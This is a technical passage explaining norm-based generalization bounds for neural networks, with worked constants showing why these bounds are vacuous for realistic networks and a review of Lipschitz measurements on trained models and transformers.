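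This version makes the claim that the weights need little precision concrete by counting how many numbers are enough to describe the network. It also makes it easy to see when the bound is vacuous. With three layers and $B\Lambda=\gamma$, a favourable case, $1/\tau^2$ is about 1,060, so even a layer with stable rank 1 gets a rank limit of 1,060. A layer of 512 units has rank at most 512 anyway, so the argument guarantees no compression.

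### What the proof leaves open about training

Theorem 1 holds for every weight vector, regardless of how it was found. It implies that a network with a small margin loss and a small complexity term has a low test error, but not that training leads to such networks. Yi and colleagues describe training as a search for a good tradeoff between margin and spectral complexity, in line with the bound. That may be a reasonable reading of what happens in practice, but the proof does not involve gradient descent.

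The converse is also unproved, and it is false in general because a network can have a very large complexity term and still generalize well. Parameter counting shows that the eight-weight example generalizes well from a modest number of examples, even though its KL divergence is 880,000.

The evidence on training is suggestive at best. Arora and colleagues trained a 19-layer image network whose training error was almost zero after 120 epochs. Its test error and their complexity measure both continued to fall after that. They take this as a sign that stochastic gradient descent implicitly lowers the measure, and leave a proof to future work. But their measure replaces the Lipschitz product with quantities measured on the data, so the result does not directly support the explanation behind Theorem 1.

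Neyshabur gave three conditions that together keep a network from being sharp, and found that a network with ten layers of 1,000 units met them about equally well at random initialization and after training. Flatness in this sense may therefore depend more on the architecture and initial weights than on training.

Training also doesn't generally make the weights smaller. In Mukherjee's experiments, the length of the weight vector grew by a factor of 1 to 3 during training. Growth alone is harmless, since scaling all the weights together leaves the normalized margin unchanged. For the explanation to work, training has to raise the margins by a larger factor than it raises the Lipschitz product.

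## Computing the bound for a given network

Computing the bound for a trained network takes five steps:

1. Choose a version of the bound.
2. Measure the norms of the weight matrices and the inputs.
3. Choose $\gamma$ and read off the margin loss.
4. Insert everything into the formula, with the constants from the proof.
5. Add the margin loss and compare the total with 1.

### The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

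The main alternative to Theorem 1 is the bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). It measures a layer by its (2,1)-norm, written $\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}$, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W_i$. Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 has (2,1)-norm 7.

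The spectral complexity of a network is

$$R = \Lambda\,\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|(W_i-M_i)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz product and the $M_i$ are reference matrices, which must be fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R\,\ln h}{\gamma\,m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),\qquad \|X\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\|x_j\|^2}.$$

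The tilde means that the notation hides logarithmic factors as well as constants. If all inputs have length $B$, then $\|X\|=B\sqrt m$ and the first term is proportional to $B/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, as in Theorem 1.

The reference matrices act like the centre of a prior. Zero is the simplest choice. The random initial weights are often better, because training may move the weights only a short way from them. For residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. The spectral norms in $\Lambda$ are still those of $W_i$, so a good reference matrix does not reduce the Lipschitz product.

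This theorem is easier to apply than Theorem 1. It holds for all $\gamma$ at once, so one may choose $\gamma$ after looking at the margins. It uses the lengths of the training inputs only, so it requires no limit on the lengths of future inputs. It also allows operations other than ReLU, each of which multiplies $\Lambda$ by the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. For max-pooling, which replaces each window of values by its maximum, this factor is 1 if the windows do not overlap and 3 if a value can belong to nine windows.

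The proof counts networks by their outputs on the training inputs. A covering number is the length of the shortest list of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same outputs as one on the list. Bartlett and colleagues build the list for a single layer using a sampling argument due to Maurey. A weight matrix is a weighted sum of matrices that each have only one non-zero entry. Averaging $k$ of these, drawn at random with suitable probabilities, reproduces the layer's outputs with a squared error proportional to $1/k$. Accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws, where $a$ is the (2,1)-norm of the layer and $b$ is the norm of its inputs, computed like $\|X\|$. Each draw has at most $2h^2$ outcomes (a position and a sign), so the list's length is at most $(2h^2)^k$.

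Later layers magnify an error in layer $i$ by at most the product of their spectral norms. The proof gives each layer a share $\alpha_i$ of the permitted error, and the shares add up to 1. If $t_i$ is the (2,1)-norm of layer $i$ divided by its spectral norm, the logarithm of the full list's length is proportional to $\sum_i(t_i/\alpha_i)^2$. This sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to $t_i^{2/3}$, and its minimum is $(\sum_i t_i^{2/3})^3$. The square root of this minimum appears in $R$. For two layers with $t_1=8$ and $t_2=1$, the best shares are 4/5 and 1/5, which give a sum of 125, while equal shares give 260.

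The last step uses the covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. The generalization gap is at most twice this complexity plus a small term for the failure probability.

### Two versions without a spectral norm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, bound the Rademacher complexity directly by a product of Frobenius norms. Their explicit result is for a network with a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. If the Frobenius norms are at most $F_1,\dots,F_d$, limits set in advance, standard steps turn it into the added term

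$$\frac{2B\,(\sqrt{2d\ln2}+1)}{\gamma\sqrt m}\prod_{i=1}^dF_i+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

An older version had $2^d$ in place of the bracket. Its proof removes the layers one at a time, and each removal doubles the bound. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, which turns the factor of $2^d$ into a term $d\ln2$ and finally into a square root. For 50 layers, the factor drops from about $10^{15}$ to 9.3. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the bound further, often removing the explicit dependence on depth.

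The remaining version counts parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with $N$ weights and $d$ layers has VC dimension at most a constant times $Nd\ln N$, and that some networks nearly reach this bound. A network with $d$ layers of $h$ units has about $dh^2$ weights, so Neyshabur and colleagues take $dh/\sqrt m$ as the value that a norm-based bound must fall below to improve on parameter counting. Parameter counting uses the ordinary training error, without norms or margins, and adds a term that is the same for every network of a given shape.

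### Which version is smallest

To compare the four, let $r=B\Lambda/\gamma$, let $s_i$ be the stable rank of layer $i$, and take $M_i=0$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the added terms are:

| Version | Added term, multiplied by $\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | $r\,d\,\sqrt{h\,(s_1+\dots+s_d)}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | $r\,(t_1^{2/3}+\dots+t_d^{2/3})^{3/2}$ |
| Product of Frobenius norms | $r\,\sqrt{d\,s_1s_2\cdots s_d}$ |
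| Parameter counting | $d\,h$ |

The second row of the table is never larger than the first, as Neyshabur and colleagues concede in the later version of their paper. This follows from two inequalities. The lengths of a weight matrix's $h$ rows add up to at most $\sqrt h$ times its Frobenius norm, so $t_i\le\sqrt{h\,s_i}$, and $(\sum_i t_i^{2/3})^{3/2}\le d\,(\sum_i t_i^2)^{1/2}$ for any non-negative numbers $t_i$. The two table rows are equal when all units in a layer have equally long weight vectors and all layers are alike. They differ most when a few units carry nearly all the weight, and the second can then be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$. For the two-layer example from the first section, with diagonal entries 4 and 3 followed by 0.5 and 1, the first row gives $19.0\,B/\gamma$ and the second gives $18.4\,B/\gamma$.

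The concession came about because Bartlett and colleagues revised their theorem. Their first version used the sum of the absolute values of all entries instead of the (2,1)-norm. That sum is large for dense matrices, so Theorem 1 gave a better bound than that version for networks whose weights are mostly of similar size.

The product of Frobenius norms is smallest when every layer is close to rank one. It grows quickly with the stable ranks because it multiplies them, whereas Theorem 1 adds them. For five layers of 1,024 units with equal stable ranks, it exceeds the Theorem 1 expression once the stable rank passes about 13.

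Parameter counting gives a tighter bound than Theorem 1 when the weight matrices have no special structure. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the most favourable case, with $r$ around 1 and all layers alike, and find that Theorem 1 improves on parameter counting only if the stable rank is well below $h/d$. For five layers of 1,024 units, $h/d$ is about 205. A square matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a stable rank of about $h/4$, or 256, so Theorem 1 does not improve on parameter counting for a network with such weights.

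### Measuring fully connected layers

The Frobenius and (2,1)-norms of a weight matrix $W$ can be computed directly from sums over its entries. The spectral norm is usually computed by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W$ and then by $W^\top$ and rescales the result. Each round shrinks the other components of $v$ relative to the one along the direction that $W$ stretches most, so the ratio $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ rises toward the spectral norm. For the matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 3, starting from $(1,1)$, the first four estimates are 3.54, 3.78, 3.92 and 3.97.

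All of these estimates are too low. Power iteration cannot overestimate the spectral norm, because no vector is stretched by more than that norm, but a bound needs a value at least as large as the true one. Small errors also compound across layers. If the estimate for every layer is 1% too low, the Lipschitz product is about 5% too low for five layers and about 40% too low for fifty.

The norm can instead be bounded from above. The Frobenius norm of $W^\top W$ is at least $\|W\|_2^2$, so its square root is an upper bound on $\|W\|_2$. Squaring $W^\top W$ and taking the fourth root of the Frobenius norm gives a tighter bound, and the squaring can be repeated. In the same example, starting with the Frobenius norm of $W$ itself, the bounds are 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) develops this idea for convolutions.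 For a single fully connected layer of 1,024 units, an ordinary singular value decomposition is fast enough to make these methods unnecessary.

After training, batch normalization rescales and shifts each unit's output by fixed amounts. These should be folded into the neighbouring weight matrix and bias before any norm is measured.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies one small array of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. The matrix $W_i$ in the theorem maps the layer's whole input to its whole output, so it contains each kernel weight many times. Many implementations instead reshape the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and compute the spectral norm of that smaller matrix.

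The spectral norm of the reshaped kernel can be much smaller than that of the convolution. For example, a 3×3 kernel of ones with one input and one output channel reshapes to a row of nine ones, which has spectral norm 3. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution replaces each pixel with the sum of nine pixels, so it multiplies a constant image by 9. If ten layers each had this threefold gap, the Lipschitz product computed from the reshaped kernels would be too small by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

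*Fantastic Four* (2019) notes that earlier work had already observed such underestimates, and provides an upper limit that is quick to compute. It reshapes the kernel in four different ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiplies it by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel. For the kernel of ones this gives exactly 9. In the paper's experiments, the limit was within 1.5 times the exact value in every layer but the first. That is good for one layer, but ten factors of 1.5 multiply to 58, so a more exact method is worth the extra computation when estimating the product. The treatment of image edges also matters. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) lists Gram iteration as a method for images that wrap around, whereas its own upper bound applies to any padding.

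The other quantities in Theorem 1 must be computed from the same large matrix. On a 32×32 image, the layer in the example has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{9\times1024}=96$ and a stable rank of 114, while the reshaped kernel has stable rank 1. The width $h$ counts every position in every channel, so a layer with 64 channels of that size needs $h=65{,}536$. Combining the spectral norm of the large matrix with the Frobenius norm of the kernel gives a much smaller number, but Theorem 1 does not cover it. Other theorems allow for shared weights. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025), the Lipschitz product uses the full convolution, and the term for each layer's size counts each kernel weight once.

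### Biases and inputs

Appending a constant 1 to the input, as described earlier, accounts for the biases in the first layer and raises the length limit to $\sqrt{B^2+1}$. If deeper layers also have biases, every hidden layer needs an extra unit that passes the 1 along. This makes the spectral norm of each of these layers at least 1, so a layer that shrinks its input no longer reduces the Lipschitz product. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, drop the biases from their analysis because there are few of them. That simplifies the theory, but the calculation for a network with biases has to include them.

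$B$ in Theorem 1 must be at least the length of every possible input, not just of the longest training image. For images of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, $B=\sqrt{784}=28$ is safe. Dividing every image by its own length gives $B=1$, but the network must then be trained on the rescaled images. Dividing all inputs by 28 and multiplying $W_1$ by 28 does not help, because $B\Lambda$ stays the same.

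The number of examples $m$ counts independent ones. Shifted or mirrored copies of training images may help training, but they do not increase $m$.

### Choosing the margin

The bound uses margins computed from the network's raw scores, before any softmax converts them into probabilities. Sorting the margins makes it easy to find the margin loss at any $\gamma$. The complexity term is proportional to $1/\gamma$, and the margin loss stays constant until $\gamma$ reaches the next training margin. So if any $\gamma$ gives a total below 1, the best $\gamma$ lies just below a training margin.

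The four training examples in the first section had margins 4, 3, 1.4 and −0.5. If the complexity term were $0.5/\gamma$, the bound would be $0.25+0.36=0.61$ for $\gamma$ just below 1.4, $0.50+0.17=0.67$ just below 3, and $0.75+0.13=0.88$ just below 4, so the best choice would be just below 1.4. If the complexity term were $2/\gamma$, the best of the three choices would be just below 3, but the bound would be 1.17, which is vacuous.

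When the complexity term is very large, minimizing the total over $\gamma$ is pointless, because the total keeps falling toward 1 as $\gamma$ grows past all the margins. At that point the margin loss is 1 and the network's norms hardly matter. Researchers therefore tend to fix the margin loss. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the 5th percentile of the training margins. Ledent and colleagues take the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the margin loss at or below 0.1 in one experiment, and in another they allow a loss of one percentage point of accuracy compared with a margin of zero. These conventions give different values for the same network, so a reported value should come with its $\gamma$.

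For Theorem 1, the union bound over candidate values of $\gamma$ costs very little. With 100 candidates, it adds $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the KL divergence.

### A network with five layers

A network for classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST might have $d=5$ layers and width $h=1024$, and be trained on $m=60{,}000$ examples. MNIST has ten classes and 784 pixels per image, so the width exceeds the number of inputs, as Theorem 1 requires.

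The KL divergence derived in the previous section, for an exactly known $\beta$, is

$$\mathrm{KL}=882\;d^2h\ln(4dh)\;r^2\,S,\qquad r=\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the stable ranks. The bound adds about $4\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}$ to the margin loss. For this shape:

- $d^2h=25\times1024=25{,}600$.
- $\ln(4dh)=\ln 20{,}480\approx9.93$.
- $882\times25{,}600\times9.93\approx2.24\times10^8$.

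The added term is therefore

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2.24\times10^8}{60{,}000}}\;r\sqrt S\approx 244\;r\sqrt S.$$

With $r=10$ and $S=50$, for instance, it would be about 17,000.

No choice of weights can make this small. If $r<1/2$, the margin loss is already 1, as the proof showed, and every stable rank is at least 1, so $S\ge5$. Inserting $r=1/2$ and $S=5$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\ge2.24\times10^8\times\tfrac14\times5\approx2.80\times10^8,\qquad 4\sqrt{\frac{2.80\times10^8}{60{,}000}}\approx4\times68.3\approx273.$$

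So the added term is at least 273 for every network of this shape whose margin loss is below 1, including one that classifies every digit correctly. For the term to drop below 1, $m$ must exceed $16\,\mathrm{KL}$, or about 4.5 billion examples. The coarse grid of values for $\beta$ in the original proof can change the 273 by a factor of at most $e$ in either direction, which still leaves the term far above 1.

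Golowich and colleagues had noted the same obstacle without working out constants. Theorem 1 can never give less than about $r\sqrt{d^3h/m}$, so it becomes trivial once $d^3h$ reaches the order of $m$. Here $d^3h$ is 128,000, about twice the number of examples. With the constants included, the formula exceeds 1 at 60,000 examples for every network with at least two layers and at least two classes.

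Parameter counting without constants gives $dh/\sqrt m=5120/245\approx21$, which is also vacuous and not a proven value either. For the two-class version of the network, with one output, the explicit theorem of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues limits the VC dimension to about 280 million. Dividing that limit by $m$ and taking the square root gives 68, before including any constant for converting a VC dimension into an error bound.

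The cruder union bound from the first section, taken over all possible 32-bit settings of the ten-class network's 3,958,784 weights, adds 27 to the training error. Its value is a tenth of the smallest that Theorem 1 can give, and it has no hidden constants.

### Checking the constants

The same calculation for the other versions shows how much depends on the care taken in a proof. Bartlett and colleagues give an explicit form of their theorem for norms with limits set in advance. Its main term is

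$$\frac{72\,\ln(2h)\,\ln(m)\,\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\,m}.$$

Each $t_i$ is at least 1, so if all inputs have length $B$, the smallest possible value for the five-layer network is 138. Extending the bound to cover any norms the network has after training doubles the constant to 144 and adds $1/d$ to every norm. For five layers of spectral norm 1, adding $1/d$ roughly doubles the product.

Much of the 138 comes from two simplifications in the proof. The proof replaces $\sqrt{\ln(2h^2)}$, which is 3.8 here, with $\ln(2h)$, which is 7.6. It also evaluates an integral from a simple lower limit instead of the best one, which the text states. Undoing both simplifications reduces the minimum to about 7. Theorem 1 is similarly loose, and the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem and finer grid from the previous section reduce its minimum to about 25.

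| Version | Smallest possible added term | Examples needed for a term below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, constants of the original proof | 273 | 4.5 billion |
| Theorem 1, sharpened constants | 25 | 38 million |
| Bartlett and colleagues, constants as printed | 138 | 4.7 billion |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, sharpened constants | 7 | 22 million |
| Union bound over 32-bit weights | 27 | 44 million |
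| Golowich and colleagues, two classes, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.05 | 150 |

The last row is a narrow exception, because the product of Frobenius norms reaches its minimum only when every matrix has rank one. Such a network depends on its input only along a single direction, so it is little more than a linear classifier. If the four hidden layers all have stable rank $s$ and $B\Lambda=\gamma$, the lowest value at which a two-class network can have a margin loss below 1, the main term is about $0.03\,s^2$. It passes 1 when $s$ is about 6 and reaches about 300 at $s=100$.

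Constants can also reverse a comparison between bounds. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues is never larger than the one in Theorem 1 when constants are ignored, but with the constants as printed, it is about 16 times larger for the five-layer network if the layers are alike and the units within each layer have weight vectors of equal norm.

Dropping the constants altogether is more misleading. Without constants and logarithms, the smallest possible added term in Theorem 1 is

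$$\sqrt{\frac{25{,}600\times\frac14\times5}{60{,}000}}\approx0.73,$$

which looks like a usable, if weak, guarantee. The proven figure is 273, larger by a factor of 374.

Published values differ in whether they include constants and logarithmic terms. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues include them all and call the results very loose. Ledent and colleagues leave both out and report that this is standard practice, partly because many papers never work out their constants. They use the numbers to compare how different bounds grow with the width of the network, which is reasonable because a constant factor does not affect growth. But a value that omits these terms is not a guarantee, even when it is below 1.

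## Finding which factors make the value so large

The added term for the five-layer network is at least 273 for any choice of weights, and ordinary weights make it thousands of times larger. The reason is easier to find with random weights, because every norm in the formula then has a known approximate value.

### The example with random weights

Keep $d=5$, $h=1024$ and $m=60{,}000$, but make every layer a square 1024×1024 matrix, so that the network takes 1,024 inputs and gives 1,024 scores. Fill the matrices with independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and variance $2/h$. This is He initialization, a common choice of starting weights for ReLU networks. Also set $B=\gamma$, so that $r=B\Lambda/\gamma$ equals the Lipschitz product. The norms are then as follows:

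- The spectral norm of a large square Gaussian matrix is about $2\sqrt h$ times the standard deviation of its entries, which here gives $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$.
- The Lipschitz product is $(2\sqrt2)^5\approx181$.
- The squared Frobenius norm is about $h^2\times2/h=2048$, so each layer has a stable rank $s$ of about $2048/8=256$.

With $S=5s$, the added term splits into four factors:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{m}}=4\sqrt{882}\times\sqrt{\frac{d^3h\ln(4dh)}{m}}\times r\times\sqrt s\approx119\times4.6\times181\times16\approx1.6\text{ million}.$$

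| Factor | Value | Source in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 119 | The 4 in Lemma 1, the tolerance $\gamma/4$ and two factors of $e$ |
| Width, depth and sample size | 4.6 | The norm of a random noise matrix, and the sum over layers |
| Lipschitz product | 181 | The worst input in the ball, stretched by the maximum in every layer |
| Stable rank | 16 | Equal noise in every weight, with a prior centred at zero |

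The example network is untrained and only illustrates scale. On an input of length $B$, its scores are typically around $0.04B$, so almost no margins would reach $\gamma=B$ and the margin loss would be about 1. Setting $B=\gamma$ assumes that the margins have grown to the length of the inputs while the weight matrices have kept their initial norms. The square output layer is also unrealistic. A ten-class output layer with the same weight variance would have a spectral norm of about 1.55, which would reduce the Lipschitz product to about 100.

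At this depth, the constants and the Lipschitz product contribute similar amounts. With 20 layers instead of five, the constants and the stable rank would stay the same and the second factor would rise to 39, but the Lipschitz product would be about a billion. The added term would then be about 80 trillion.

### Constants

The factor of 119 is $16e^2$ rounded up. One $e$ allows for using an approximate value of $\beta$, and the other allows for relative errors that compound from layer to layer.

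The sharper PAC-Bayes theorem and the finer grid described earlier cut the constant to about 11 and the added term to about 145,000. The remaining factor of $e$ is unnecessary in this case. Lemma 2 includes it to allow for noise in each layer of up to $1/d$ of the layer's spectral norm, which is 20% in this network. The proof uses noise of only about 0.004% of the spectral norm, so the compounding of noise across layers hardly matters. Removing this $e$ leaves a constant of 4 and an added term of about 53,000. These are large improvements, but the bound is still far from useful.

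### The norm of a random matrix

The width enters the second factor through the noise matrices. Let $U$ be a noise matrix with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation $\sigma$. It maps a fixed input of length 1 to a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt h$, and the unit-length input it stretches most to a vector of length about $2\sigma\sqrt h$. Tropp's inequality, applied to all five layers at once, guarantees only that this largest length is at most $4.46\,\sigma\sqrt h$. The inequality also introduces the logarithm in the bound, which Yi and colleagues avoid by bounding the length of a random vector instead of the norm of a random matrix.

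Depth enters the bound because the proof adds up the largest possible effects of the noise in all five layers, as if they pushed the output in the same direction. Independent noise partly cancels, so the combined effect is typically about $\sqrt5$ times that of one layer, rather than 5 times. The other $\sqrt5$ in the second factor comes from adding up the stable ranks.

The bound also loses tightness because Lemma 2 limits the length of the change in the whole score vector, while Lemma 1 only requires each score to move by less than $\gamma/4$. If the change spreads evenly over 1,024 scores, each one moves by only 1/32 of that length, so the bound loses a factor of 32. With ten classes, the factor is about 3.

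### The worst input in the whole ball

The Lipschitz product describes an input that every layer stretches as much as it can. Typical inputs are stretched much less. In a He-initialized layer, each entry of $Wx$ for a fixed input $x$ is Gaussian with variance $2\|x\|^2/h$, so the squared length of $Wx$ averages $2\|x\|^2$. ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, which removes half of the squared length on average. The layer and ReLU together therefore keep the average squared length unchanged. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) give this property as a reason for studying He initialization in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*.

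In the example, an input of length $B$ typically still has length about $B$ after four hidden layers. The last layer has no ReLU and raises the length to about $1.41B$. The bound allows for $181B$, 128 times as long. A factor of 32 arises because the bound uses each layer's largest stretch, $2\sqrt2$, while an average direction is stretched by only $\sqrt2$. The remaining factor of 4 arises because the bound ignores how much the four ReLUs shorten the vector.

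The proof has to cover every input in the ball, including unusual ones, and the first layer does stretch some input by the full factor of 2.83. But for the bound of $181B$ to be accurate, the output of the first layer would also have to point in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. Independent random matrices are unlikely to line up like this. If we remove the ReLUs and multiply the five matrices together, the product has a spectral norm of about 22, according to random matrix theory. Assuming that the layers line up therefore makes the bound about 8 times too large for that linear network, and this factor grows quickly with depth.

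Dirksen and colleagues prove a stronger result for very wide random ReLU networks without biases. It concerns the true Lipschitz constant, the smallest upper bound on how much the network stretches the distance between any two inputs. For a network with one output and $L$ hidden layers, this constant grows only like $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. Going from five hidden layers to 50 increases that expression by 37%, while the product of spectral norms would grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The theorem requires a width far above the number of inputs, so it does not cover the square example, but it shows that the exponential growth can come entirely from multiplying the norms.

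The true Lipschitz constant is difficult to use in the bound because computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for networks in general. Lemma 2 would also need to change, because its proof bounds the effect of noise from each layer on the rest of the network, which requires a limit on how much the layers after each one can stretch their input.

### Equal noise in every weight

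The factor of 16 is the square root of the stable rank. When every weight has the same noise and the prior is centred at zero, every squared weight counts equally in the KL divergence, whether or not the weight affects the predictions. In a random matrix, many directions contribute to the sum of squared weights, because the squared singular values range from nearly 0 to about 8, with an average of 2.

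In the example, the untrained network contains no information about the training data, yet its KL divergence in the proof is about $9\times10^{15}$ nats, which shows that this divergence can have very little to do with learning. Nearly all of it comes from the random initial weights, which could have been recorded before anyone saw the data. If the prior were centred at those weights instead of at zero, the divergence would be zero.

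Using equal noise for all weights loosens the bound more when the weights differ more in sensitivity. Suppose that all weights have the same size, but one in a hundred affects the scores 100 times as strongly as the others. With equal noise, the sensitive weights limit how much noise any weight can have. Giving them less noise and the others more would reduce the KL divergence by a factor of about 25 and the added term by a factor of 5. This assumes that the prior can use the same unequal variances, so we would have to know before training which weights will be sensitive, or accept an extra penalty in the bound for adapting the noise afterwards.

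In the random example, the weights within a layer are statistically alike, so this effect is probably small. Trained networks have more structure. Yi and colleagues say the output can be especially sensitive to the weights in convolutional filters.

### How much noise a typical input tolerates

In the example, the proof permits noise with $\sigma\approx7.4\times10^{-7}$. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.044, about 60,000 times as large. A network that needed weights this precise to work would be extremely fragile.

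On a typical input, the network tolerates much more noise. A rough calculation that tracks average squared lengths through the layers suggests that noise with $\sigma=0.02$ changes each score by about $0.05B$, so all 1,024 changes would very probably stay below the tolerance of $B/4$.

If the theorem allowed this noise level, the added term would fall from 1.6 million to about 58, so the proof's conservative estimate of how noise spreads accounts for a factor of about 27,000. But the bound would still be vacuous, because each of the network's 5.2 million weights would contribute about 2.4 nats to the KL divergence. With only 60,000 examples, the average contribution would have to be far smaller for the bound to be non-vacuous.

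As the comparison with parameter counting by Neyshabur and colleagues already suggested, any improvement must come from the structure that training adds.

### Lipschitz products after training

Training alone does not reduce the Lipschitz product. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the true Lipschitz constant from above by the product of the layers' norms and from below by the largest norm of the network's Jacobian over the training inputs.

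In a toy example with points in a plane, the input region is small enough to sample densely. A search over a million points found a largest stretch of 144, which is close to the lower bound of 136 and well below the product of the layers' spectral norms, 389. The network changed fastest near the boundary between classes, and there were training points nearby.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, the two numbers differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around $10^{27}$ before training. To check whether the lower number was much too low, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images at which a smaller network, ResNet18, was most sensitive, and tested a million mixtures of them. The stretches increased by less than a factor of 2.

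This is good evidence that the product is almost uninformative about how the network behaves on realistic images. The evidence doesn't rule out a much larger stretch at some input that looks nothing like an image, and Theorem 1 has to allow for such inputs because its noise condition covers the whole ball.

Khromov and Singh also followed fully connected networks during training on MNIST1D, a small data set of one-dimensional signals. With 256 hidden units per layer, the product grew by a factor of 66 and the lower number by a factor of 63. With 65,536 units, the factors were 10 and 40. The common cross-entropy loss pushes weights to keep growing, but training with squared error produced similar growth. Growth in the product worsens the bound only if the margins grow by a smaller factor.

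A training method can also limit the norms directly. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 using AdamW, a standard optimizer, with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. They trained another using Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a small, known spectral norm, and reduced the weights' large singular values after every step. Both networks reached about 45% accuracy, but the Lipschitz product was 7,618.8 for the AdamW network and 15.2 for the Muon network.

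Those figures use a rescaled spectral norm. In a fully connected network, the rescaling cancels between layers, leaving only a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, which is $\sqrt{10/3072}\approx0.057$ for CIFAR-10. In ordinary spectral norms, the products are therefore about 435 and 0.87.

So two networks can be equally accurate even though their products differ by a factor of 500. The normalized margin probably improved by a smaller factor, because the constrained network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unmodified images, which suggests smaller margins. Theorem 1 would still give a vacuous bound with a product of 0.87, because the ratio $r$ cannot fall below 1/2 without pushing the margin loss to 1, and the bound still includes the constants, the width and the stable ranks.

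### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Limiting the norms becomes harder in larger models. Newhouse and colleagues also trained 145-million-weight transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on internet text. For these models, accuracy means how often the model correctly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

| Largest norm allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
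|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| No limit (standard model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

An activation is a number that the network calculates between input and output. The table gives the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens. For the model with the bound of $10^{264}$, it was only 160, so the model operates far from its worst case on real text. The standard model has no finite bound because some of its components, such as ordinary attention, can magnify a change without limit. The constrained models use modified versions of these components.

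Newhouse and colleagues adapt the calculation to attention and to residual connections, which combine each block's output with its input, so their bounds are not plain products of spectral norms. Theorem 1 does not cover transformers, so inserting $10^{264}$ into its formula would not give a valid bound. As in the five-layer example, though, the number is large because the calculation multiplies worst cases over many layers. Newhouse and colleagues note that their bound rises rapidly with depth unless every matrix has norm at most 1, and the model lost nearly half its accuracy under that limit.

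On an easier task, keeping the Lipschitz bound small did not hurt performance. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss on held-out text was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger reference model, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the reference may have been poorly tuned.

### Why noise fades in a trained network

Arora and colleagues tested the proof's assumption about noise directly on VGG-19, a 19-layer image network that they had trained on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and measured the relative error in each later layer. The error fell rapidly as it moved up the network, whereas in Lemma 2's worst case each layer would magnify the noise by its full spectral norm.

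Noise fades when a layer stretches the signal more than it stretches random noise. Consider a layer with weight matrix $W$ and $h$ inputs, and let $x$ be the signal that enters it. Gaussian noise of length $\varepsilon\|x\|$ spreads over all directions, so it leaves the layer with a length of about $\varepsilon\|x\|\,\|W\|_F/\sqrt h$. The signal leaves with length $\|Wx\|$. Arora and colleagues define the layer cushion $\mu$ as the largest number for which

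$$\mu\,\|W\|_F\,\|x\|\le\|Wx\|$$

holds for the signals from all training examples. Dividing the two lengths shows that the relative error after the layer is at most about $\varepsilon/(\mu\sqrt h)$.

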